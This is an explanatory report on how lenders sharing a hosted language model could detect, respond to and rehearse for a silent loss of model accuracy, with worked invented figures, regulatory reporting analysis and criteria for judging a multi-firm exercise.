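OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before moving live traffic. The saved files are well suited to this comparison. Request settings can also be incompatible with the new model. Recent Claude models reject a temperature of zero, so a lender that moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 without removing that setting gets visible errors instead of decisions.

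Switching to the backup also disrupts the monitoring. The running total is calculated from a healthy accuracy of 95%, which the lender measured on the old model. At 30 checks a day, the lender needs about a month to measure the backup's accuracy with similar precision, and during that month it would struggle to notice a fault in the backup.

A better response to weak evidence is to run both the main model and the backup and give staff the files on which they disagree. In the earlier example, the two models disagree on about 96 of the lender's 2,000 files on a normal day, and on about 153 if a fault adds 60 errors on random files.

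Both models would still be wrong together on about 54 files. If staff decide the 153 disputed files and get one in ten wrong, the lender makes about 69 wrong decisions a day, fewer than the 100 it makes with a healthy model alone. This arrangement reduces errors even if the alarm is false, so the lender doesn't have to be confident there is a fault before starting. It requires 2,000 more model requests a day and about eight people's time.

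### Moving decisions to staff

Staff can take over from the model whatever the cause, but there may not be enough of them. If one underwriter decides 20 applications a day, at 20 minutes each, each lender needs 100 underwriters to replace the model, and all twelve lenders need 1,200.

Suppose also that each lender can move 20 qualified people from other work, and that agencies can supply 80 more at short notice across the whole market.

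| Invented example, per day | One lender switches | All twelve switch |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters needed | 100 | 1,200 |
| The lenders' own staff | 20 | 240 |
| Agency staff | 80 | 80 |
| Applications decided | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| Applications left waiting | 0 | 17,600 |

When all twelve lenders use the same plan, they can decide only 27% of applications, but a lender that tests the plan alone would conclude that it works. If the lenders sent staff only the disputed files, they would need about 92 people in total, well below the 320 available.

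The queue puts pressure on staff to work faster, and they may then do worse than the model. The degraded model is still right 92% of the time, so moving decisions to staff who are right 90% of the time adds 40 errors a day at each fully staffed lender. The lender may also be tempted to move the people who re-check its decisions to work on the queue, since they are already trained. It could then no longer measure whether the model or the staff were getting better or worse.

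### Stopping

A lender can stop using its model at once to prevent more wrong decisions. But at 92% accuracy, this would block 1,840 right decisions a day along with 160 wrong ones. Stopping is easier when a model only advises people, as at the Michigan hospital that paused its sepsis alerts, because the staff can carry on without it.

If only one lender stops, its applicants may go elsewhere. If its 2,000 daily applicants spread evenly across the other eleven lenders, each of those lenders would get about 182 more. Because they use the same degraded model, together they would make the wrong decision on about 160 of these applicants, as the first lender would have. The first lender would avoid some bad loans, but the applicants would be no better off.

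A partial stop makes more sense. The lender could pause decisions on only its largest loans, or only the kinds of application in which staff have found the new errors, and keep deciding the rest.

### Which past decisions to reopen

If the lender took 35 days to notice the fault, it made 70,000 decisions in that time and got 5,600 of them wrong. The fault caused about 2,100 of those errors, and the other 3,500 would have happened anyway.

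Reviewing every file by hand at 20 a day would take one person 3,500 working days, or 35 people 100 days. Reviewers would find about eight errors in every 100 files, but they could not tell from the files which three the fault had caused.

A look-back review can be much smaller if the lender reruns all 70,000 applications through the repaired model and reopens only those whose verdict changes. The rerun should reverse nearly all of the 2,100 wrong decisions that the fault caused. Some other verdicts will change by chance. If 1.3% do, as in the repeated runs of an unchanged Llama model described earlier, that adds about 900 files. The lender then reopens about 3,000 files, which would take one person 150 working days, or ten people three weeks.

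The rerun can also show when the fault began. About 26 verdicts a day should change by chance before the fault, and about 86 a day should change after it starts. The lender should therefore extend the rerun to days before the suspected start, until the daily count settles at about 26.

The repaired model will repeat most of the 3,500 ordinary mistakes, so this review won't find them. Rerunning the files through the backup model would find about half, or 1,700. The backup's verdicts differ from the original ones on about 5,400 files, of which about 3,700 are real errors, including those 1,700. Using the backup makes the review take 270 working days instead of 150, but an applicant wrongly refused in a normal week deserves a second look as much as one refused because of a fault. A backup also helps if the provider has retired the original version before the review starts.

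The order matters as well as the list:

1. Loans that the lender has approved but not paid out, because it may still be able to stop them.
2. Refusals, newest first, because those applicants are the most likely to still want the loan. If half of the 3,000 changed verdicts are refusals, ten people can reopen them in about eight working days.
3. Loans already paid out. The lender usually can't cancel these, but it can avoid lending the borrower more and offer help before payments are missed.

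To test whether the review missed anything, staff can re-examine a random sample of 300 files whose verdict didn't change in the rerun. They should find about 16 errors. If they find 30, the fault probably caused errors that the rerun didn't reveal, or the inputs have shifted too. If the inputs have shifted, rerunning files through the same model changes almost no verdicts, so the lender has to select files for review by their contents, such as every application with one of the redesigned payslips.

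All of this requires the lender to have kept the original applications, the prompt and the model name for each decision. It should save them before changing anything.

### Whether the lender has to report it

The main EU and US rules don't clearly require a lender to report a loss of model quality that involves no outage or break-in. The UK's general duty of openness probably requires a lender to report such a loss if it is serious.

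The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. Under DORA, an incident has to compromise "the security of the network and information systems" and also harm data or the firm's services. Sixty more wrong loan decisions a day clearly harm a service, but they probably do not compromise security when nobody has broken in and the servers are responding normally.

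The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for a major incident. To count as major, an incident without a malicious intrusion has to affect critical services and cross at least two thresholds. The invented fault could easily cross two, because it lasts more than 24 hours and its costs could exceed €100,000. Lost revenue counts as a cost. If half of the fault's errors are wrongful refusals, losing €100 on each of those 1,050 applicants comes to €105,000. The fault might also cross a third threshold, which is affecting more than 10% of the clients using the service. It gives wrong answers to only 3% of applicants, but everyone who applied might count as affected.

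Whether a lender must report the event depends on whether it counts as an incident, and the rules can be read either way. DORA's definition of resilience includes the quality of financial services, and its definition of a critical function covers "defective" performance. But the European Commission defines a loss of data integrity as "non-authorised modification of data", and a wrong verdict is new data that nobody has modified. Under the current wording, a lender has a reasonable case for not reporting, though asking its supervisor would be safer.

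The rule for measuring duration can also favor firms that investigate less, because a firm that can't determine when an incident began counts from when it detected the problem. A lender that repairs the model within a day and never checks when the fault began might stay under the 24-hour threshold, while a more careful lender that dates the fault from its records has a 35-day incident.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 26, as reproduced by SpringLex, deployers must monitor such systems. If they have reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform its provider and the authorities. That could oblige a lender to stop using a system on fairly weak evidence. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for credit scoring until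 2 December 2027. Private lenders' existing systems will come under the Act only if their designs change significantly after that date, and it is unclear whether new weights from the model's maker would count as such a change.

Providers of high-risk systems must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A lender can be a "provider" under the Act if it builds a loan system on a hosted model and puts it into service under its own name. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, and the general start date in the amended *Article 113* is 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear whether Article 73 binds any lender before December 2027.

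The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. It also cites a loan refused because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. But an incident is reportable only if it leads to serious harm. For fundamental rights, the draft counts only large-scale interference, such as a system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Errors concentrated on one ethnic group might qualify, but random errors probably would not. The Commission had not published a final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

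A lender might not have to report random errors under either DORA or the AI Act. DORA might not require a report if nothing compromised the lender's security. Where a firm already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the European Commission's draft treats DORA as equivalent.

Where Article 73 does apply, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft counts software updates and configuration changes as such alterations, so a lender may have to notify the authorities before it tries different versions. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but those reports don't go to their customers.

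The UK Treasury can designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under the financial regulators' oversight, but it had designated none by 1 April 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), described the regime as covering a failure in, or disruption to, a supplier's services. She did not specify whether a service has "failed" if it responds on time but gives wrong answers. The UK's operational resilience rules also centre on disruption to important services, which fits an outage better than a fall in accuracy. But the Financial Conduct Authority's Principle 11 requires firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. That would probably include a fault that had led a lender to wrongly refuse a thousand people.

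American model-risk guidance helps even less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking agencies on 17 April, advises banks to monitor the models they buy and to consider weaknesses that could affect several models at once. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a hosted language model that decides loan applications. It also sets no enforceable standards, so it can't create a duty to report, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG (2026).

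## Writing the scenario, running it across firms and judging the result

Two groups of people take part in an exercise like this. The controllers run it and know the whole story, while the participants, who work for the lenders, see only what would reach their own desks. The controllers' copy of the twelve-lender scenario contains these values:

| Element | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Twelve, each with 2,000 decisions and 30 re-checks a day | Assumed |
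| Cause | Rewritten sampling code sometimes loses the most probable token | Borrowed from Anthropic's fault of August 2025 |
| Start | Tuesday 1 June 2027 | Assumed |
| Requests affected | 1 in 30, at random, at every lender | Assumed |
| Accuracy | Falls from 95% to 92% | Assumed, within the range of 1 to 5 points |
| Direction of the errors | 37 more wrongful refusals and 23 more bad approvals a day at each lender | Assumed, because it follows from the rows above |
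| Overlap | The additional errors fall on different applicants at each lender | Assumed, because the fault is random |
| Why the provider misses it | It tests long tasks, in which the model recovers, and can't read the lenders' files | Borrowed from August and September 2025 |
| Time to notice | 35 days for a lender alone, 3 if all twelve pool their checks | Assumed, because it follows from the loss and the number of checks |
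| End | The provider reverses the change on Monday 5 July | Assumed, but close to the 30 days that misrouting lasted in 2025 before the first fix |
| Verdicts that change by chance in a rerun | 1.3% | Measured, on a benchmark |

The 1.3% is the only measured figure, and it doesn't come from loan files. The scenario is still useful because it is meant to be possible and demanding, but its totals shouldn't be quoted as forecasts.

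The cause of the degradation determines the direction of the errors, so a scenario author who wants a particular balance of errors has to choose a cause that produces it. If a lender normally approves 1,200 applicants a day and refuses 800, random flips change more approvals than refusals because there are more approvals. About 38 correct approvals become refusals and 25 correct refusals become approvals, while the flips also correct three or four existing mistakes.

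### Counting the harm

The total is a simple product:

Additional wrong decisions = deployers × decisions per day × added error rate × days hidden

If the lenders work alone, the total is 12 × 2,000 × 0.03 × 35 = 25,200, of which about 15,400 are wrongful refusals and 9,800 are bad loans. If they pool their checks and notice after 3 days, the total is 2,160. Each day between noticing the loss and acting on it adds another 720.

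Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the total, so the formula alone doesn't show which input matters most. But the days hidden depend on the size of the loss, because a larger loss is easier to detect. Recalculating the detection time for different losses gives these totals for all twelve lenders:

| Loss of accuracy | Additional errors per day | Total if each lender checks alone | Total if they pool their checks |
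|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 240 | About 65,000 in 272 days | About 5,400 in 23 days |
| 3 points | 720 | 25,200 in 35 days | 2,160 in 3 days |
| 5 points | 1,200 | About 17,000 in 14 days | About 1,400 in just over a day |

Pooling divides the total by about twelve in every row. Raising the loss from one point to five divides the total by only about four, so the larger loss does less harm. The time to notice therefore matters more than the size of the loss, and an author who wants a harder scenario shouldn't simply make the model worse.

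The 272 days are unrealistically long, because the provider or some other check would probably end the fault sooner. If the provider always fixes it on day 35, lenders that each check on their own suffer 8,400 extra errors from a one-point loss, 25,200 from a three-point loss and about 17,000 from a five-point loss. The worst fault is then one that the provider fixes just before the lenders would have noticed it, so three points is a demanding choice.

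### A milder version and a more severe one

In the milder version, six lenders buy the model through a cloud that the fault doesn't reach. The other six lose one percentage point of accuracy. After 10 days, the provider finds the fault, fixes it and tells its customers. The 2025 sampler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 lasted the same length of time. The total is 6 × 2,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 1,200 additional errors, or 200 at each affected lender.

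No lender could have used its own checks to detect a loss this small within 10 days, so this version tests what happens after the announcement. An affected lender has to find 200 errors among 20,000 decisions. If it reruns them all through the repaired model, about 260 verdicts will also change by chance, so fewer than half the files it reopens will contain an error caused by the fault.

The severe version combines a fault with a recession. All twelve lenders request the model through an alias, and new weights lower accuracy by three points in the same week that the recession lowers it by two. Within about two weeks, the lenders notice that something is wrong, but they blame the recession and tighten their lending rules. Over the ten weeks that the fault lasts, the lenders make 12 × 2,000 × 0.05 × 70 = 84,000 additional errors, of which the fault causes 50,400.

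In the severe version, the new weights make the same mistakes at every lender, so applicants who shop around are also harmed. If the correlation between two lenders' errors stays at 0.7, the share of sound applicants whom three lenders all refuse doubles, from 3.5% to 7%. This version is less plausible than the main one, because careful lenders don't let their model update automatically. But it gives participants a partial remedy to find, since a lender that goes back to the earlier weights recovers three of the five points.

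### A version in which accuracy holds

A model can also become unfair without making more mistakes. Suppose 400 of each lender's 2,000 daily applicants have recently moved to the country, and new weights make the model approve fewer of them and more of everyone else.

| Per lender, per day | Recent arrivals, before and after | Other applicants, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10, then 19 | 40, then 31 |
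| Bad approvals | 10, then 1 | 40, then 49 |
| Accuracy | 95%, then 95% | 95%, then 95% |
| Approval rate | 60%, then 55.5% | 60%, then 61.1% |

Overall accuracy, the overall approval rate and the accuracy for each group stay the same. The harm formula gives zero because the added error rate is zero. Yet each lender wrongly refuses nine more recent arrivals a day, or 3,780 across the twelve lenders in 35 days.

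A lender that compares approval rates by group would detect the fall from 60% to 55.5% in about five days, because it can count every decision. Detecting the rise in wrongful refusals would take about 180 days, because the sample of decisions it checks includes only six recent arrivals a day. A lender that doesn't record who belongs to the group can't make either comparison. Even a clear fall in approvals is only a reason to investigate, since the people applying may have changed.

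The House of Commons Treasury Committee has heard similar worries. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, it received a good deal of evidence on opaque credit decisions and on AI shutting out the most disadvantaged customers. An organiser who has time for only two versions should probably run this one alongside the main scenario, because a lender can do well on the main one without ever looking at its refusals by group.

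### Five weeks at one lender

Each week the participants at a lender receive a packet of the reports they would normally see. This is what one of the twelve might receive in the main scenario:

| Week | Errors in 210 re-checked files | Approval rate | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usual week in May | 10 or 11 | 60.0% | None |
| 1 to 7 June | 14 | 59.6% | The provider's status page shows no problems |
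| 8 to 14 June | 19 | 59.1% | A broker complains about two odd refusals |
| 15 to 21 June | 13 | 59.5% | An advertising campaign brings in younger applicants |
| 22 to 28 June | 18 | 58.9% | The lenders hold their usual monthly call on 24 June |
| 29 June to 5 July | 20 | 59.5% | The provider's support desk knows of no fault |

The first week is weak evidence of a problem, because a healthy lender finds 14 or more errors in about one week in six. Nineteen errors is more worrying, because a healthy lender finds that many in only about one week in a hundred, though among twelve healthy lenders it would still happen about six times a year. Then the count drops to 13, which gives anyone who had begun to worry a reason to stop. The advertising campaign is an innocent explanation for whatever follows.

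If this lender kept the running total described earlier, with a threshold that gives one false alarm a year, its alarm would go off in the week of 22 June. The delay would be longer than the 14-day average but well within the normal range.

The controllers shouldn't write these numbers by hand, because people tend to invent trends that are too smooth. They can have a computer draw each lender's weekly error count at random, using an error rate of 8% for affected lenders and 5% for unaffected ones, and leave the results unchanged. An affected lender has about one chance in twenty of drawing 10 errors or fewer each week, so in some weeks a lender will look healthy during the fault, and its participants will honestly tell the others that they see no problem.

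Together the lenders have much stronger evidence. In the first week they re-check 2,520 files and should find about 202 errors instead of the usual 126, an excess of nearly seven standard deviations, which chance can't explain. They have this evidence by 7 June, four weeks before the provider acts, but no single lender has more than a twelfth of it.

The packets also have to match each firm's actual monitoring. If a lender runs 1,260 saved files through its model every day, the controllers should work out what that check would show and include the result in the lender's packet. The lender would probably find the fault on the first day and should get credit for it.

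### Keeping the fault secret

If an exercise opens with "your model's accuracy has fallen to 92%", participants can still rehearse switching models and reviewing old decisions, but they skip the hardest part, which is working out from a few ambiguous reports that anything is wrong. Telling them nothing doesn't work either, because they know they are in an exercise and will look for a problem.

One solution is to keep participants unsure which problem to look for. The organiser can announce an exercise about AI suppliers that may involve an outage, an intrusion, a worse model, a change in applicants or no event, and then choose among these by lot. Some rounds must contain no event, because otherwise a firm could pass every time by blaming the model, and the organiser could not measure how often the firm raises false alarms.

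Running the exercise over the full five weeks also helps. If participants get one packet a week and spend half an hour on it between other tasks, they can overlook a bad number as they might in real life. Running all five weeks in one afternoon puts 14, 19, 13, 18 and 20 side by side, which makes the pattern much easier to see.

The comparison between firms works best in three steps:

1. Each firm receives only its own packet. It may call the provider or another lender whenever it likes, but the controllers don't suggest it.
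2. The firms meet on their usual monthly call, which takes place whether or not there is a fault. Anyone may raise a concern, and the controllers don't put one on the agenda.
3. After the last packet, the controllers give everyone the same sheet. It lists the number of files that each lender checked, the number of errors, the model name and the cloud through which the lender buys the model.

The organiser can then tell two kinds of failure apart. If the firms diagnose the fault within an hour of getting the sheet but had never asked one another for the numbers, they need an agreement to share. If they still can't diagnose it, they need better analysts, or a common definition of an error.

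A firm can test itself more realistically with planted files. With one senior manager's consent, the controllers copy old applications, swap the verdicts, and add about six a week to the files that staff re-check. No applicant is affected, and staff don't know about the test. The firm finds out how many wrong verdicts its reviewers catch in ordinary work, and whether anyone reports the increase in errors. The senior manager has to step in before anyone switches off a model that is working properly.

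Someone also has to play the provider. That person should know only what a provider would know at that point in the scenario, and should answer the first calls by saying politely that the service is operating normally. If the provider admitted the problem as soon as a lender asked, the exercise would be too easy.

### What counts as a pass

The organiser should set the criteria before the first packet goes out. The thresholds below are judgments, and a firm could reasonably choose stricter ones.

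| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time to suspicion | The firm records the model as a possible cause within two working days of the point at which a running total of its own figures would raise an alarm | It still blames its applicants or staff when the exercise ends |
| Time to contact others | It asks the provider and at least one other lender within a day of becoming suspicious | It contacts nobody, or asks only whether the service is up |
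| Quality of the decision | It responds in proportion to the evidence and sets a deadline for further checks | It abandons the model after one bad week, or keeps waiting with no deadline |
| Identifying affected cases | It retrieves the application, prompt and model name for at least 95 of 100 past decisions chosen at random, and dates the start of the fault to within two days | It can't reconstruct what the model saw |

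The time each firm takes to suspect a problem is counted from when its own figures first gave it reason to, because the number of errors a firm sees depends heavily on luck. A lender that happened to draw 24 errors in the first week should react sooner than one that drew 11. Counting from 1 June for every lender would mostly reward those with the worst numbers.

Judges should assess each decision by the evidence the firm had that day. A lender that abandons its model after finding 14 errors in the first week will avoid a lot of harm in this scenario, but the same rule would make it abandon a healthy model in one week out of six. In a round without a fault, a firm that investigates, finds nothing and carries on has passed.

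For the retrieval test, the controllers pick 100 real decisions from the previous month and ask for the records, so they don't need to invent any data. This test is worth running even without the rest of the exercise, because every look-back review depends on those records.

The twelve responses also have to work together. If every lender's plan relies on the same 80 agency underwriters, each plan can pass on its own even though the group would fail. Judges can check for this by asking all twelve lenders for their staffing plans on the same day. The provider's response can also affect the whole group. In its account of the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report, UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. Controllers could therefore end one round with the provider taking the model offline, which turns the hidden fault into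 an outage.

### How the results can mislead

Even with empty rounds and weekly packets, participants pay more attention than they would in an ordinary June. The measured time to suspicion is therefore probably shorter than it would be in practice, and a firm that passes narrowly should assume it would fail in a real case.

The packets can also make the evidence clearer than it would be in practice, because their counts include every error. Real reviewers miss some errors and so take longer to notice a loss. A firm can use planted files to measure its own catch rate, which the controllers can then build into its packets.

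A firm that passes at one level of degradation may still fail at a lower one, because a smaller loss can stay hidden for longer and do more harm. Firms may also prepare only for the fault they have rehearsed. After a round with a sampler fault, participants will know to ask the provider about its sampler, but that won't help them when the cause is a payroll company redesigning its payslips.

The firms that take part may not be typical. The Bank of England invites the most important firms to join its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* voluntarily, in rotation. A voluntary test of silent degradation would probably attract firms that already monitor their models, and their results would be a poor guide to how a small lender would fare if it had bought a loan product and never asked which model the product uses.

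The harm total is also easy to misuse. A wrongly refused £500 loan counts the same as a wrongly refused mortgage, and the total applies only if an event occurs that might reach a given endpoint once in 5 to 25 years. A newspaper that reported "AI fault could cause 25,200 wrong loan decisions" would be repeating an assumption about twelve fictional lenders.

### What the authorities are testing

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and published its report on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks. It noted that the Bank and the FCA ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and told them to start. The tests were meant to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", a phrase that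 suggests sudden price falls more than a slow rise in wrong loan decisions.

The Bank replied on 1 April. Its deputy governor, Breeden, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis are valuable tools for understanding AI. She said the Bank is analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and will use the results in its wider stress tests. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. With foreign counterparts, it is developing simulations of AI trading agents to learn when they might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

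None of this work is about a shared model that quietly gets worse, although the trading simulations also concern many firms acting alike. The Bank had not hurried because its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent, and that she aimed most of her criticism at the Treasury.

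Firms also write scenarios together. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the industry, maintains the Dynamic Scenario Library. UK Finance describes the library as the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms test. Breeden says the group's AI Taskforce has published two AI scenarios, both about attackers who use new AI technologies. A silent degradation scenario would fit the library's purpose and reach more firms there than as a one-off exercise.

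Later plans have kept the same emphasis on attacks and disruption. In April 2026 the Bank launched that year's operational stress test, which examines disruption at a cloud company and other suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027. Business Quarter reports that in October the industry group simulated trouble at a global cloud provider, and that in December financial authorities planned to practise coordinating during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank's current system-wide exercise already includes some AI trouble, but Claims Journal describes this as a fall in AI companies' valuations and a setback to the technology's development.

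None of the published descriptions of these exercises mentions a model that stays available but becomes less accurate. The Bank of England may still include this failure in its 2027 operational test, since it hasn't published the full scenario. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI are tying the financial system together more closely through common technologies and providers, and this shared dependence makes silent degradation dangerous.

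The AI Consortium's final publication could also help. The Consortium's members discussed slow, correlated errors in June, and it promised the publication for later in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which the Bank started in July, could help too. It brings firms with access to advanced models together with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The forum deals with cyber security, but firms that already meet there could exchange error counts with little extra effort.

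### Whether model-risk testing already covers this

A sceptical risk manager could say that banks already have to do all this. The Bank wrote its 2023 principles for managing model risk to apply to any technology, including AI. Breeden's letter adds that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, has discussed independent validation and continuous monitoring of AI models with chief risk officers. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank stressed that existing rules apply to AI. If a lender follows those rules and measures its model's accuracy properly, an invented story about June 2027 may only take up its time.

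For a single lender, this objection is mostly right. An exercise could easily take as many staff hours as labelling the 1,260 saved files, and the lender would still have no alarm afterwards.

But testing inside one firm can't show what happens between firms. Each of the twelve lenders can follow the rules, re-check 30 files a day and reasonably conclude in the first week that it has no clear evidence of a problem, even though their combined figures show one almost beyond doubt. One firm's validation also can't reveal that its eleven competitors plan to hire the same underwriters. And a firm might see no reason to revalidate a pinned model, because the model's name and weights haven't changed since the firm approved it.

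The case for an exercise gets weaker as monitoring improves. If all twelve lenders ran saved files every day, the main scenario would probably end on 2 June, and the organiser would do better to choose the redesigned payslips, which this check can't detect.
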